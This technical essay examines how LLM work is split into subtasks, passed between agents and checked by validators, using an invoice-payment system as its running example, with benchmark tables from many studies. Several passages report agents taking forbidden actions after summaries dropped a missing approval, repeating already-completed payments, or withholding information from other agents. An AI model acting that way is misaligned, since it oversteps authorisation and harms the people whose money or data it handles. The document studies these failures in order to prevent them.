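Retries alone did little, so the gains came from splitting the parts that failed. In the online shop, a fixed plan did much worse than no plan. GPT-3.5 needed to split tasks that a current model could probably finish directly, but the rule of splitting only what fails is still useful, because a stronger model fails less often and therefore splits less.

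The rule works only if failures can be detected reliably and the first attempt does no harm. The invoice system can extract all the fields at once, then extract them one at a time if the amounts don't add up. The rule doesn't suit payments, because paying the wrong account does harm even if the system then detects the error.

### Leaving the plan to a model

Liu and colleagues compared six methods on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Two methods planned the work and carried it out in separate calls. One followed its plan in a fixed order, and the other arranged the subtasks in a dependency graph. Another method, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and acting, and chooses each action after seeing the previous result.

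| Benchmark | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Dependency-graph plan | Best of the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 32.8 | 93.5 | 90.8 | Chain of thought, 93.5 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 17.1 | 50.1 | 48.0 | Fixed-order plan, 52.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 83.6 | 86.2 | 84.3 | ReAct, 89.9 |
| Story containing 5 trivia answers | 46.5 | 49.6 | 64.3 | Dependency graph, 64.3 |
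| Story containing 10 trivia answers | 51.4 | 51.3 | 63.9 | Dependency graph, 63.9 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 60.3 | 63.2 | 65.2 | Dependency graph, 65.2 |
| Average | 48.6 | 65.7 | 69.4 | |

The dependency graph has the highest average score, but its lead over chain of thought comes entirely from the two story tasks. Without them, chain of thought averages 73.2 and the dependency graph 72.1. The story tasks suit the graph because the model can look up each trivia answer separately and then write the story, whereas each line of a mathematical solution depends on the one before. The graph also used roughly four times as many tokens as the single-call methods, and the fixed-order plan used ten times as many on the story with five answers.

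To reduce this computation, Liu and colleagues built a system that chooses a method for each question. A model picks the method, and a second call scores its confidence in the answer. If the score is below 0.7, the system tries another method, moving towards those that use more computation. About 85% of the final answers came from methods that use a single call. On the programming benchmark, the system scored 88.6% with an average of 846 tokens. Starting from a random method instead scored 87.2% and used 2,782 tokens, so choosing the first method well mainly saved tokens.

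They also tested whether a larger model helps more as the planner or as the worker, pairing Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters in all nine combinations on the MATH benchmark. A larger worker raised accuracy much more than a larger planner. Workers trained to reason at length beat ordinary ones at every size, but when used as a planner, the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model produced more plans in an invalid format. These results favour using the stronger model as the worker, at least for mathematics, provided the planner follows instructions reliably.

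### How small to make each subtask

Splitting a problem and merging the results can also fail. Suppose a model answers an easy problem directly 97% of the time. If it splits the problem in two, solves each half with 99.5% success, and gets the split and the merge right 98% of the time each, it solves the whole problem only 95% of the time. On a harder problem, with 70% success directly and 95% on each half, the same split raises success to 87%. Splitting starts to help at some level of difficulty between these two.

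In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues (2025) found such crossing points with Llama 3 70B. In their method, the model either splits a problem or declares it small enough to solve. The method repeats this step for each part and then merges the solutions. Each part has a label that other parts can refer to. If the task is to replace each word in a list with its length and reverse the result, P-1 finds the lengths and P-2 reverses the output of P-1. The scheduler uses that reference to determine that P-1 must come first.

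For a fair comparison, the competing methods made several attempts and chose among the answers, so that all methods used similar amounts of computing. On the task of joining one letter from each word in a list, splitting began to do better somewhere between 20 and 50 words when the prompts included examples of that task. When the prompts had only general examples and the competitor was chain of thought, it began to do better between 10 and 20 words. On the reversal task, this happened between 5 and 7 words. All of these thresholds would probably be higher for a stronger model, so a split that improved accuracy two years ago may now lower it.

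The closest test to the invoice system is in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026). It split the decision about the value-added tax on an invoice into five subtasks: classify the goods, find the country whose rules apply, look up the rate, check for exemptions, and decide whether the customer must account for the tax instead of the supplier. One, two, three or five workers shared these subtasks, while the tools and checks stayed the same. For comparison, a single agent did the same work without the surrounding control program. Each design handled 40 invented cases five times.

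| Design | Accuracy | Wrong runs (of 200) | First error in choosing the country | First error in the final decision | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75.5% | 49 | 30 | 19 | 11,899 |
| One worker | 72.0% | 56 | 23 | 33 | 11,317 |
| Two workers | 83.0% | 34 | 0 | 19 | 14,590 |
| Three workers | 83.0% | 34 | 7 | 17 | 13,591 |
| Five workers | 77.0% | 46 | 6 | 39 | 15,845 |

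The two-worker design split the task once, after the choice of country, and errors in that choice disappeared. With five workers, most errors moved to the final decision, where a worker with a narrow view had to reconcile the other workers' records. The better designs kept the last three decisions together. Finer cuts also made the system more fragile. When Santos replaced one record with a false but well-formed one, the designs with more workers degraded most.

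With only 40 cases, none of the four main comparisons was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. Extra tokens might also explain part of the lead, although a single agent with a longer prompt and a similar token budget reached only 76.5%. The table is better evidence about where errors move than about how many workers to use.

Robotics research supports a similar conclusion. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* warns that coarse goals overwhelm a robot's low-level controller, while very fine ones add coordination work. It also requires each skill to end in a state from which the next can begin, which is a useful test for where to cut any task. In *StructRL*, Yin, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained a robot model with rewards for completed subtasks. The success rate was 40.2% with no such rewards, 50.4% with an average of five per task and 37.6% with 52. The comparison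 with splitting AI tasks is loose, because the subtasks provided training signals rather than being run as separate calls, and the decline came partly from the growing total reward.

### What splitting adds to reasoning models

Much of the evidence so far comes from models that reasoned briefly or not at all. A reasoning model can split a problem within one call, but it doesn't always do so. In *D-CORE*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorted Qwen3-8B's reasoning by type. On multi-turn tool tasks, the model rarely broke the problem down and spent much of its reasoning revisiting earlier conclusions. Accuracy fell as they combined more subtasks into one request, and it rose when they imposed a plan on the model.

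They then trained the model to split tasks itself. They had it solve tasks one subtask at a time, guided by reference solutions, then trained it on the combined record before a further stage of reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on the multi-turn part of BFCLv3, a benchmark of tool use, rose from 33.0% to 63.8%, and the 14-billion-parameter version's rose from 36.6% to 67.4%. This suggests training can replace at least some of the help an imposed plan gives. xLAM2-8B, a similar-sized model specialised in tool use, scored 69.1%, so this method isn't the only way to reach that level.

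On short, self-contained problems, explicit splitting can greatly reduce accuracy. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested recent open-weight models on 200 competition maths problems, using either one call with chain of thought or a fixed pipeline of four calls. Accuracy fell from 86.5% with one call to 45.0% with the pipeline for Gemma-4-12B, from 81.5% to 55.5% for gpt-oss-20B, and from 71.0% to 55.5% for Granite-4.1-8B. Much of the drop occurred because later calls could not see the original problem. When every call could see it, the pipelines still reached only 82.0%, 78.0% and 65.5% respectively, so the extra calls brought no gain in accuracy.

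The two results are compatible. A short maths problem fits easily into one context, and the model can work through it in order. In a tool task over several turns, the model must keep track of unfinished work while new results arrive, and Qwen3 did this badly without a plan. Explicit splitting is therefore most likely to help a reasoning model when the input is long, when unrelated work has filled the context, or when the model demonstrably fails to plan. Both experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters. The strongest models probably gain less, judging by how well GPT-5.4 and competing models handled several problems in one prompt.

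For the invoice company, this favours fewer subtasks than the original six. One call could read the email, extract the fields and match the purchase order, with the invoice available throughout. A program could then check the arithmetic and the order's price limit before a second call decides whether to pay. If the first call often fails on invoices with dozens of lines, the company could split only those, keeping the quantity, price and amount of each line together.

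## Passing results on and merging them

Every split also has a drawback, because each worker receives only its own part of the job and later subtasks receive only what that worker passes on. If the extraction call leaves out the delivery address, the matching call can't use it to choose between two similar purchase orders.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) derives this cost from the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. If *Y* is the correct answer, *C* the full context and *M* a message written from that context, then:

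I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

Here I is mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A message can lose information about the answer but can't add any, so an ideal reader of the full context does at least as well as an ideal reader of the message. Real models are not ideal readers, and *PACE* (2026) notes that the result applies to them only if both designs have the same budget of reasoning tokens and the single agent doesn't reason worse as its context grows. If its reasoning does get worse, splitting can still perform better, provided that the benefit of shorter contexts outweighs the information lost in hand-offs.

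### Three sources of loss

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate what the cut loses from what the models lose. Their system divides a long text into chunks, gives each chunk to a worker, and has an aggregator merge the results. They compare four scores, each an average over many cases and above zero:

- S₀: the score of the correct answer
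- S₁: the score of the best possible aggregator, given perfect worker results in the agreed format
- S₂: the score of the actual aggregator, given the same perfect results
- S₃: the score of the actual aggregator, given the workers' actual results

The share of the ideal score that the system keeps is then:

S₃/S₀ = (S₁/S₀) × (S₂/S₁) × (S₃/S₂)

S₁/S₀ measures the loss from the cut, S₂/S₁ the loss from the aggregator and S₃/S₂ the loss from the workers. The equation is exact because S₁ and S₂ cancel. If each loss is defined as minus the natural logarithm of its ratio, the three losses add up to the total. For example, ratios of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 give losses of 0.05, 0.11 and 0.22, which total 0.38. Since e^−0.38 is about 0.68, the system keeps 68% of the ideal score. An improvement would help most where the loss is largest, which here is in the workers.

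The loss from the cut depends on the format of the results as well as on the task. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a list, which the system has cut into three chunks:

| Chunk | Second-smallest only | Two smallest |
|---|---|---|
| 41, 3, 88, 23 | 23 | 3, 23 |
| 7, 56, 12, 72 | 12 | 7, 12 |
| 64, 19, 35, 90 | 35 | 19, 35 |

The correct answer is 7. If each worker follows the original instruction and returns the second-smallest number in its chunk, the aggregator receives 23, 12 and 35. Each number is correct for its chunk, but 7 is not among them, so no aggregator can recover it. If each worker returns its two smallest numbers, the aggregator can pick 7 from the six it receives. Returning only the smallest from each chunk would also work on this list, but it would fail whenever the two smallest numbers were in the same chunk.

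Xu and colleagues had a planner, the model Qwen2.5-72B, rewrite the workers' instructions, and it made this change from one number to two. The rewritten instructions scored higher than instructions that simply told each worker to solve the problem for its own chunk. By Xu and colleagues' definitions, part of this gain must come from a smaller loss at the cut, because the workers now return different information, although they count the gain as a smaller aggregator loss.

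### When chunks beat the whole text

When all three losses are close to zero, splitting makes little difference. When the loss from the cut dominates, better models don't help, because the results lack something the aggregator needs. Xu and colleagues call this the silo effect. They call a model's errors on long inputs brain fog, and when these dominate, splitting the input into chunks helps most.

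In the brain-fog regime, weaker models reading chunks can outperform a stronger model reading everything. The proof assumes that the strong model's loss grows faster than linearly with the length of the text. The chunked system's loss grows at most linearly, since each extra chunk adds a limited amount, so the chunked system must do better beyond some length. For instance, let *T* be the length in tens of thousands of tokens, and suppose the strong model's loss is 0.01*T*² and the chunked system's is 0.05*T*. The losses are equal at 50,000 tokens. At 20,000 tokens the strong model keeps 96% of the ideal score and the chunked system 90%, but at 100,000 tokens they keep 37% and 61%.

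Real losses can't grow like this forever. A model that guesses on four-option questions still gets 25% right, so its loss levels off at about 1.39. Only measurement can show whether the crossing point falls at a length anyone uses.

Xu and colleagues tested six tasks on inputs of 128,000 tokens, with chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens:

| Task | GPT-4o mini, whole text | GPT-4o mini, best chunk size | Llama 3.1 70B, whole text | Llama 3.1 70B, best chunk size |
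|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: find the value paired with a key | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Arithmetic: find the *k*th largest or smallest number | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Open questions about a text | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Summaries | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Naming a hidden character in a script | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

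The scores are accuracy, except that open questions use F1 and summaries use ROUGE, which both measure overlap with reference answers. GPT-4o, a stronger model, scored 0.33 on the arithmetic task when it read the whole list, so both weaker models beat it by working in chunks. On retrieval, GPT-4o scored 1.00 without splitting. The table somewhat favours chunks because it reports the chunk size that turned out best for each task.

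Splitting the script into chunks did not help with the hidden-character task. Llama's score rose from 0.04 with the smallest chunks to 0.17 with the largest, probably because the clues lie in conversations far apart in the script. Overlapping neighbouring chunks by 1,000 tokens made no difference on this task and lowered Llama's score on open questions from 0.63 to 0.54 at its best chunk size.

A developer can find a good chunk size by running the system on a handful of sample documents at each candidate size and keeping the size with the best average score. Xu and colleagues tried this on open questions and summaries with three models. Five documents per size gave the same score as an exhaustive search in four of the six cases, and ten documents did so in five. Three documents matched it only once, so the extra samples are worth running.

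### Long texts and newer models

All these models date from 2024, and newer ones read long texts much better. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. Up to 128,000 tokens, most of them lost about the same number of points each time the length doubled, which is a slower decline than the crossover proof assumes. Beyond that, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 declined gradually, while Claude Opus 4.5 dropped 12 points between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. The safe length also depends on the task. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), leading models did well at 128,000 tokens, but their scores fell sharply when the questions became harder.

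*Recursive Language Models* shows the same effect with GPT-5. The OOLONG benchmark requires the model to classify nearly every line of a 131,000-token text and combine the results. OOLONG-Pairs requires it to compare nearly every pair of lines in a text of only 32,000 tokens. The other two tests consist of questions about program code and research questions to be answered from a thousand documents.

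| Method | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs | Code questions | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads the text directly | 44.0 | 0.1 | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| Summaries whenever the context fills up | 46.0 | 0.1 | 58.0 | 70.5 |
| Text stored outside the context, no calls to other models | 36.0 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 88.0 |
| The same, with one level of calls | 56.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 91.3 |
| The same, with up to three levels of calls | 58.0 | 76.0 | 58.0 | 92.0 |

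GPT-5 scored zero on the research questions when reading the text directly because the documents don't fit into its context. Storing the text outside the context was enough to get most of the gain on those questions. Separate calls mattered more on OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs. There, the model can write a program that uses a call to classify each line and then assembles the pairs itself. The program makes no merging errors if its code is correct. On OOLONG-Pairs, one level of calls cost an average of $0.33 per question, compared with $0.16 for reading the text directly. The summary method is a weak comparison because the much smaller GPT-5-nano wrote the summaries.

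Adding levels can make results worse. With Qwen3-Coder, a second level lowered the OOLONG score from 48 to 26, and the model's frequent syntax errors may explain why. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reproduced the method with DeepSeek v3.2. One level raised its OOLONG score from 0% to 42.1%, but on simple retrieval, recursion reduced accuracy from 100% to 70% and increased the time per question from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. Each figure comes from a single run of 20 samples.

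OOLONG scores for newer models also need some caution. *LCM* (2026) excluded runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the public dataset behind the questions and recalled the answers.

A poor split can hurt a strong model even when each call is short. On a benchmark of linked reasoning problems, recursive calls raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6% but lowered its score on the computer science problems from 40.4% to 11.0%. Hints about how to divide the problems raised the computer science score to 46.0% and the overall score to 65.6%.

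### Summaries of summaries

Workers can process chunks of a text in parallel, but in a long job one agent often hands over to the next through a written note. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured what such notes lose, using 56 small text games with hidden rules. An agent given no information almost always failed, while one given a 300-character statement of the rules almost always succeeded, so the rules fit in a short note.

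In one setup, a single agent played each game eight times and kept its whole history. In the other, a chain of eight agents played once each, and each agent left a 300-character note for the next. All six models did worse in the chain. For most of them, including GPT-6 Astra, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent did on its fourth attempt.

Liu then varied what the agents could read. These are GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores, out of 5, over the last four attempts at the ten games where the chain lost most:

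| What the next agent receives | What the note's writer can read | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and its own attempt | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The full record of every attempt so far | 3.47 |
| The full record of every earlier attempt | No note | 4.29 |
| Everything, because the same agent continues | No note | 4.24 |

Changing agents did not lower the score when the new agent received the record. Compressing the record once lowered it by about 0.8 points, and writing each note from the previous note lowered it by another 1.8, or 70% of the total loss. This share was 82% for GPT-6 Astra and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. A rule that takes several attempts to discover never gets into the note if each writer sees only one attempt and doesn't know which observations matter. Asking the writer to revise the old note or keep a list of confirmed and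 open points hardly helped. Raising the limit to 1,500 characters helped because a longer note has room for observations as well as conclusions.

Summaries do less harm when agents can still consult the original work. *You don't need long context* (2026) tested small contexts that the system summarises whenever they fill up. On software repairs in several programming languages, a 48,000-token limit raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A 16,000-token limit lowered it by 2.0 and 1.6 points. A coding agent can reread the files if its summary leaves something out, whereas Liu's agents had only the note. For a dispute over a half-delivered order, the invoice company should keep every email and write each new summary from the emails themselves.

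### What to put in a hand-off

A hand-off note can mention a problem without preventing the action it should block. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied invented office tasks in which one model call correctly found that an approval was missing, another wrote the hand-off, and a third chose what to do. After several rounds of free summarising, 97.2% of the hand-offs no longer described the missing approval as binding, and the forbidden action was taken in 31.9% of the runs. Summaries that preserved a fixed set of fields reduced these figures to 27.8% and zero.

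Sun and colleagues also replayed 64 hand-offs, most of them damaged, and got forbidden actions in 85.2% of runs. This fell to zero when they added four fields covering whether to stop, what is missing, who can supply it, and what to do in the meantime. The stop label mattered most, since forbidden actions still occurred in 7.0% of runs with only the other three fields. A prompt to check authorisation reduced the rate to 1.6% but left the damaged record in place for anyone who used it later. A company would probably see a rate lower than 85.2%, because the agents in the study had instructions not to treat a mere caveat as a reason to stop. For a changed bank account, the invoice system's hand-off could read "STOP. New account unconfirmed. A clerk must phone the supplier. Hold the invoice until then." A phrase such as "bank details recently updated" would make the next call more likely to pay.

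*Handoff Debt* (2026) compared ways for one coding agent to take over unfinished work from another, ranging from seeing only the files to replaying every event. A full replay becomes impractical on longer jobs. The paper's structured notes record what changed, what evidence the first agent saw, what remains uncertain, what the next agent should verify and what it may need to undo. *MarkovSim* (2026), a system for running engineering simulations, allows hand-offs only through documents with a fixed format. The agent that carries out the plan never sees the original problem description, so each step must make sense on its own.

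The most useful content to pass on depends on what the receiver has to decide. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) measured the information lost when agents passed on pooled conclusions instead of the facts behind them. The matching call should therefore report "same supplier and amount, different delivery address" rather than just "probable match". More text isn't always necessary, though. When the sender knew which row of a table the receiver needed, a 10-token message was enough, while sending the whole 16-row table took 124 tokens.

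Even a correct record may not change what the receiver does. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) describes models that repeated an operation even though the hand-off recorded it as complete. In the invoice system, this could mean paying an invoice twice. The payment program should keep its own list of paid invoices and refuse duplicates, whatever the hand-off contains.

### Fourteen ways for agent teams to fail

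*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) catalogues failures in records of real runs. Human experts studied 150 records and grouped the failures into 14 failure modes. A language model then applied the same labels to a larger set, for a total of 1,642 records from seven systems.

| Where the failure arose | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 44.2% | Disobeying the task instructions; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
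| Coordination between agents | 32.3% | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
| Verification | 23.5% | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly |

In one run, an agent had information that login names must be phone numbers but didn't pass it on to the supervising agent. The supervisor didn't ask for it, and the logins kept failing. Changing the system's design can prevent some of these failures without a better model. In ChatDev, a system that imitates a software company, two such changes raised the success rate by 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points.

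The shares describe the systems and models of that period and would shift with a different design. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that three of the modes, including lost conversation history, don't arise when each agent holds its own context, although other failures do. How often a failure occurs is also a poor guide to how much it matters. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the catalogue to agents that investigate faults in computer systems and found that incorrect checking best distinguished failed runs from successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

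A dropped currency in the invoice system could fall under all three headings. Suppose a Danish supplier sends an invoice for 20,000 kroner, worth roughly $3,000. The extraction call reads it correctly, but the hand-off to the matching call has no field for the currency. The matching call receives "20,000", finds a purchase order for 20,000 and reports a match. The spending cap compares the same two numbers and doesn't block the payment, so the company pays $20,000, about $17,000 too much.

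A missing field is a fault in the specification. If the field existed and the extraction call left it blank, the same error would count as withheld information, and the matching call's failure to request it would be another coordination failure. The spending cap didn't catch the error because it compared numbers without units. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the missing field is a loss from the cut, so a more accurate extraction model wouldn't prevent it.

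The simplest fix is to include the currency in the amount, so that the hand-off contains "DKK 20,000" and a validator can reject a number without a currency. Keeping extraction and matching in one call would remove this hand-off.

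## Checking each result before the next step

A validator that rejects an amount without a currency stops the error before the matching call can use it. In a check-and-retry loop, the system passes on each accepted result and replaces each rejected one with a new attempt. How much this helps depends on three rates, which a developer can estimate from past cases.

### The check-and-retry formula

Let *e* be the share of attempts that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong results that the validator catches, and *f* the share of good results that it wrongly rejects. Each attempt ends in one of four ways:

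| | Validator accepts | Validator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Good result | (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) | (1 − *e*)*f* |
| Wrong result | *e*(1 − *d*) | *ed* |

Let *w* be the chance that an attempt is wrong and the validator accepts it, or *e*(1 − *d*), and let *ρ* be the chance that the validator rejects an attempt. If attempts are independent, the loop returns a wrong result on the first attempt with probability *w*, on the second with probability *ρw*, on the third with probability *ρ*²*w*, and so on. These add up to *w*/(1 − *ρ*). Since 1 − *ρ* is the chance that the validator accepts an attempt, good or bad:

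error among accepted results = *e*(1 − *d*) / [(1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *e*(1 − *d*)]

The average number of attempts is one divided by the same denominator.

Suppose again that each invoice subtask is one step with a 5% error rate, and that a validator rejects 80% of wrong results and 5% of good ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the validator accepts 9,025 of the 9,500 good results and 100 of the 500 wrong ones. The error rate among accepted results is 100 in 9,125, or 1.1%. If rejected results are retried, each step takes 1.10 attempts on average. The probability that all six steps succeed is 0.936, compared with 0.735 without checks.

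*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this formula that allows several checks per attempt. Each independent check multiplies the odds of an error by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*), which is about 0.21 here. A check helps only if the validator rejects wrong results more often than good ones (*d* > *f*). False rejections waste time and also raise the error rate among accepted results. If *f* rises from 5% to 50%, the average number of attempts rises to 2.06 and the error rate nearly doubles, to 2.1%, because each extra attempt is another chance for a wrong result to get through.

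A working system also needs a limit on retries. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) shows that the limit doesn't change the error rate among accepted results, but it means the system can also fail by running out of attempts. With a limit of three, the invoice validator would reject every attempt at a step in about one in 1,500 cases. The company could send those cases to a clerk.

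### When a retry repeats the mistake

The formula fails badly if a new attempt repeats the last one's mistake. Suppose the model misreads 5% of invoices, in the same way on every attempt, and the validator is another model with an independent 80% chance of catching the misreading each time. With unlimited retries, every misreading eventually gets through, after five attempts on average. The error rate per step is again 5%, and all six steps succeed with probability 0.735, as if there were no validator. Even with a limit of three attempts, 49% of the misreadings get through, compared with 20% if the system stops at the first rejection.

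A validator that applies a fixed rule would reject the same misreading every time, so retries that repeat it would cost money and still fail. The system should compare each new result with the rejected one and stop retrying if they match.

A retry is more useful if something changes between attempts, such as the quality of the scan, the model, or the information in the prompt. The reason for the rejection is often the easiest thing to add. If the model is told that "the lines add up to 1,840 but the total is 1,480," it can check for swapped digits instead of just guessing again, as it would after a bare rejection.

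Errors are probably not independent, even in simple arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra chains of steps. At each step, it had to multiply a number by a constant, add another constant and keep the last 16 digits. It made an error in 4.9% of steps on average, but the rate varied sharply from one number to another. A step that had failed once was therefore more likely than average to fail again.

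Adding more checks helps less when they tend to miss the same errors. In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) gives an example in which half of the results are wrong, each check catches 70% of errors on average, and two verdicts on the same error have a correlation of 0.3. After five checks, 4.7% of the accepted results are wrong, about twenty times the 0.24% expected if the checks were independent. The errors left after the early checks are mostly ones that this type of validator tends to miss, so the later checks catch few of them.

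No number of checks can remove errors that a validator can never detect. If a tenth of the invoice system's errors are undetectable, the error rate per step can't fall below about 0.5%, and the six steps can't all succeed more than about 97% of the time. Extra checks can even make accepted results less reliable. In Han's model, this happens when fewer good results than wrong ones pass nearly every time, because a long series of checks then removes the good results faster.

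Han's numbers come from theory and simulation, but he cites an experiment by Tsui (2025) that measured such a blind spot in 14 open models. On average, the models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves, although they caught the same errors when these came from someone else. A validator should therefore at least be a separate call that receives the result as outside work. Han recommends also using a different model family, a different kind of input or an independent source of evidence.

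### How often to check

A system can check after every step or let several steps pass and redo the whole group if the check fails. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the system checks after every *k* of them, and a check costs *c* times as much as a model call. If the checks are perfect, the expected cost in model calls is:

cost = (*n*/*k*) × (*k* + *c*) / (1 − *e*)ᵏ

If a system checks its work after every *k* steps, a task of *n* steps has *n*/*k* groups, and the system redoes any group that fails its check. Each attempt at a group takes *k* calls plus *c* calls for the check, and it succeeds only if all *k* steps are right. For 16 steps with an error rate *e* of 5% per step and checks that take one call each, the total is on average about 34 calls with a check after every step, 25 with a check after every four, and 39 with a single check at the end. Checking less often reduces the calls used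 for checks but increases the number of steps redone after an error. The best interval grows roughly with the square root of *c*/*e*.

Zhao and colleagues used this formula to choose in advance how often to check their arithmetic chains. Without checks, GPT-6 Astra completed 51 of 100 chains of 16 steps. With a check after every four steps, it completed 99 of another 100, using the equivalent of 25.2 calls per chain instead of 16. A program had already combined each group of steps into a single formula, so these checks were much easier than most real ones.

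They also gave the model chains of 16 linked maths problems. When it received the whole chain in one call, it solved every problem in 64 of 70 chains. With a separate call for each problem, the full history and no checks, it did so in 65. With separate calls, short contexts and a check on each problem, it did so in all 70. Because this last design both shortened the context and added checks, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

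The cost formula applies only to work that the system can redo. The invoice system could extract all the fields and match the purchase order before a check, but it needs a check immediately before the payment, whatever interval the formula gives.

### What a validator has to go on

Validators differ most in the information they can compare a result with.

| Validator | Example in the invoice system | What acceptance shows | What it tends to miss |
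|---|---|---|---|
| Format or rule | The amount has a currency and the lines add up to the total | The result is well formed and consistent with itself | A wrong value that is plausible |
| Executable test | The payment file loads in the bank's test environment | The result works in the cases tested | Cases that nobody tested |
| Comparison with records | The bank account agrees with the supplier file | The result agrees with what the company already holds | Errors in the records themselves |
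| Model judge | A second model reads the invoice and the proposed match | The result looks right to that model | Mistakes that both models make |
| Trained step-level validator | A model scores each line of the reasoning behind a match | Each step resembles steps that people marked as right | Wrong steps that are well written |

In *DIANOIA*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish three situations for checking a result. With complete verification, running the result determines whether it is correct, as when a benchmark defines a program as correct if it passes the tests. With pseudo-verification, a model estimates whether the result is correct. In the third situation, there is no external validator, only weak signals such as the model's own confidence.

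The system has three calls propose solutions, then runs or checks the proposals, reviews them, and combines them into a final answer. With Qwen3-30B, the reviewers were wrong 5.8% of the time on programming tasks, where they could see the results of running the code, and 17.5% of the time on school maths, where they had only the verdict of a validator model. In maths, 94.0% of the answers the validator accepted were right, and it accepted 86.6% of the right answers. If about 83.6% of the proposals were right, matching the base model's accuracy, the validator caught only about 72% of the wrong ones. The 94.0% figure can't be assumed for other tasks, because it depends on how often the proposals are wrong.

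The quality of the validator mattered more when the base model improved. Yang and colleagues also tested a simpler method, in which the model generated three answers and the same validator chose one. With Qwen3-30B, this raised accuracy from 76.0% to 78.4% on programming and from 83.6% to 87.0% on maths. With the newer Qwen3.6-35B, the gain on programming grew to 4.8 points, but maths accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.8%. The drop is too small to count as real harm, but the earlier gain had disappeared. A company that upgrades its main model should therefore test whether its old validator still helps.

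Results from DIANOIA also support giving reasons with rejections. In 5.5% of its correct programming answers, every initial proposal had failed its tests, and the final call repaired one using the reviewers' comments. On VitaBench, a set of long interactive tasks with no exact validator, the full system raised a larger model's pass rate from 29.5% to 45.0%. Even rough checks may therefore be worthwhile when a model fails most of the time, although using several proposals and repairs also contributed to that gain.

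### How often validators are wrong

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) collects measurements from 58 studies of validators. Most of these validators score answers during model training. The table below applies three pairs of error rates from the survey to the invoice system, again assuming a 5% error rate per step and independent attempts.

| Validator | Wrong results accepted | Good results rejected | Error per step after checking | Attempts per step | Six steps succeed |
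|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | None | 5.0% | 1.00 | 0.735 |
| Rule that compares with a known answer | 0% | 10.4% | 0% | 1.17 | 1.000 |
| Language model as judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 2.1% | 1.23 | 0.882 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a trained scoring model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.2% | 1.73 | 0.990 |

The rates come from maths problems, so the last three columns only illustrate what validators of this quality would do. The rule has an unfair advantage because it compares results with the right answer, which a live system rarely has. The trained scorer rejects nearly two in five good results, but it protects against errors much better than the model judge does and needs about half an attempt more per step. When retrying is easy and an error would be serious, a strict validator is usually the better choice.

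Rule-based checks mostly err by rejecting good results. Four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correct answers written in a different notation. An invoice rule that treats "20,000.00" and "20000" as different amounts would make the same mistake. Developers can fix most of these errors by converting values to one format before comparing them.

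Executable tests more often accept wrong results, because they cover only some cases. In 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, a program that searched for weaknesses found a wrong repair that passed the tests. Writing more tests with a model can cause the opposite problem. In one experiment, 61.9% of model-written tests for repairs were defective and rejected the correct repair. *VerifierBench* (2026), which evaluates validators that models write for agents' tasks, found some that rejected every result they received. Developers should therefore try a new validator on a few known good results and a few known bad ones before putting it in a loop.

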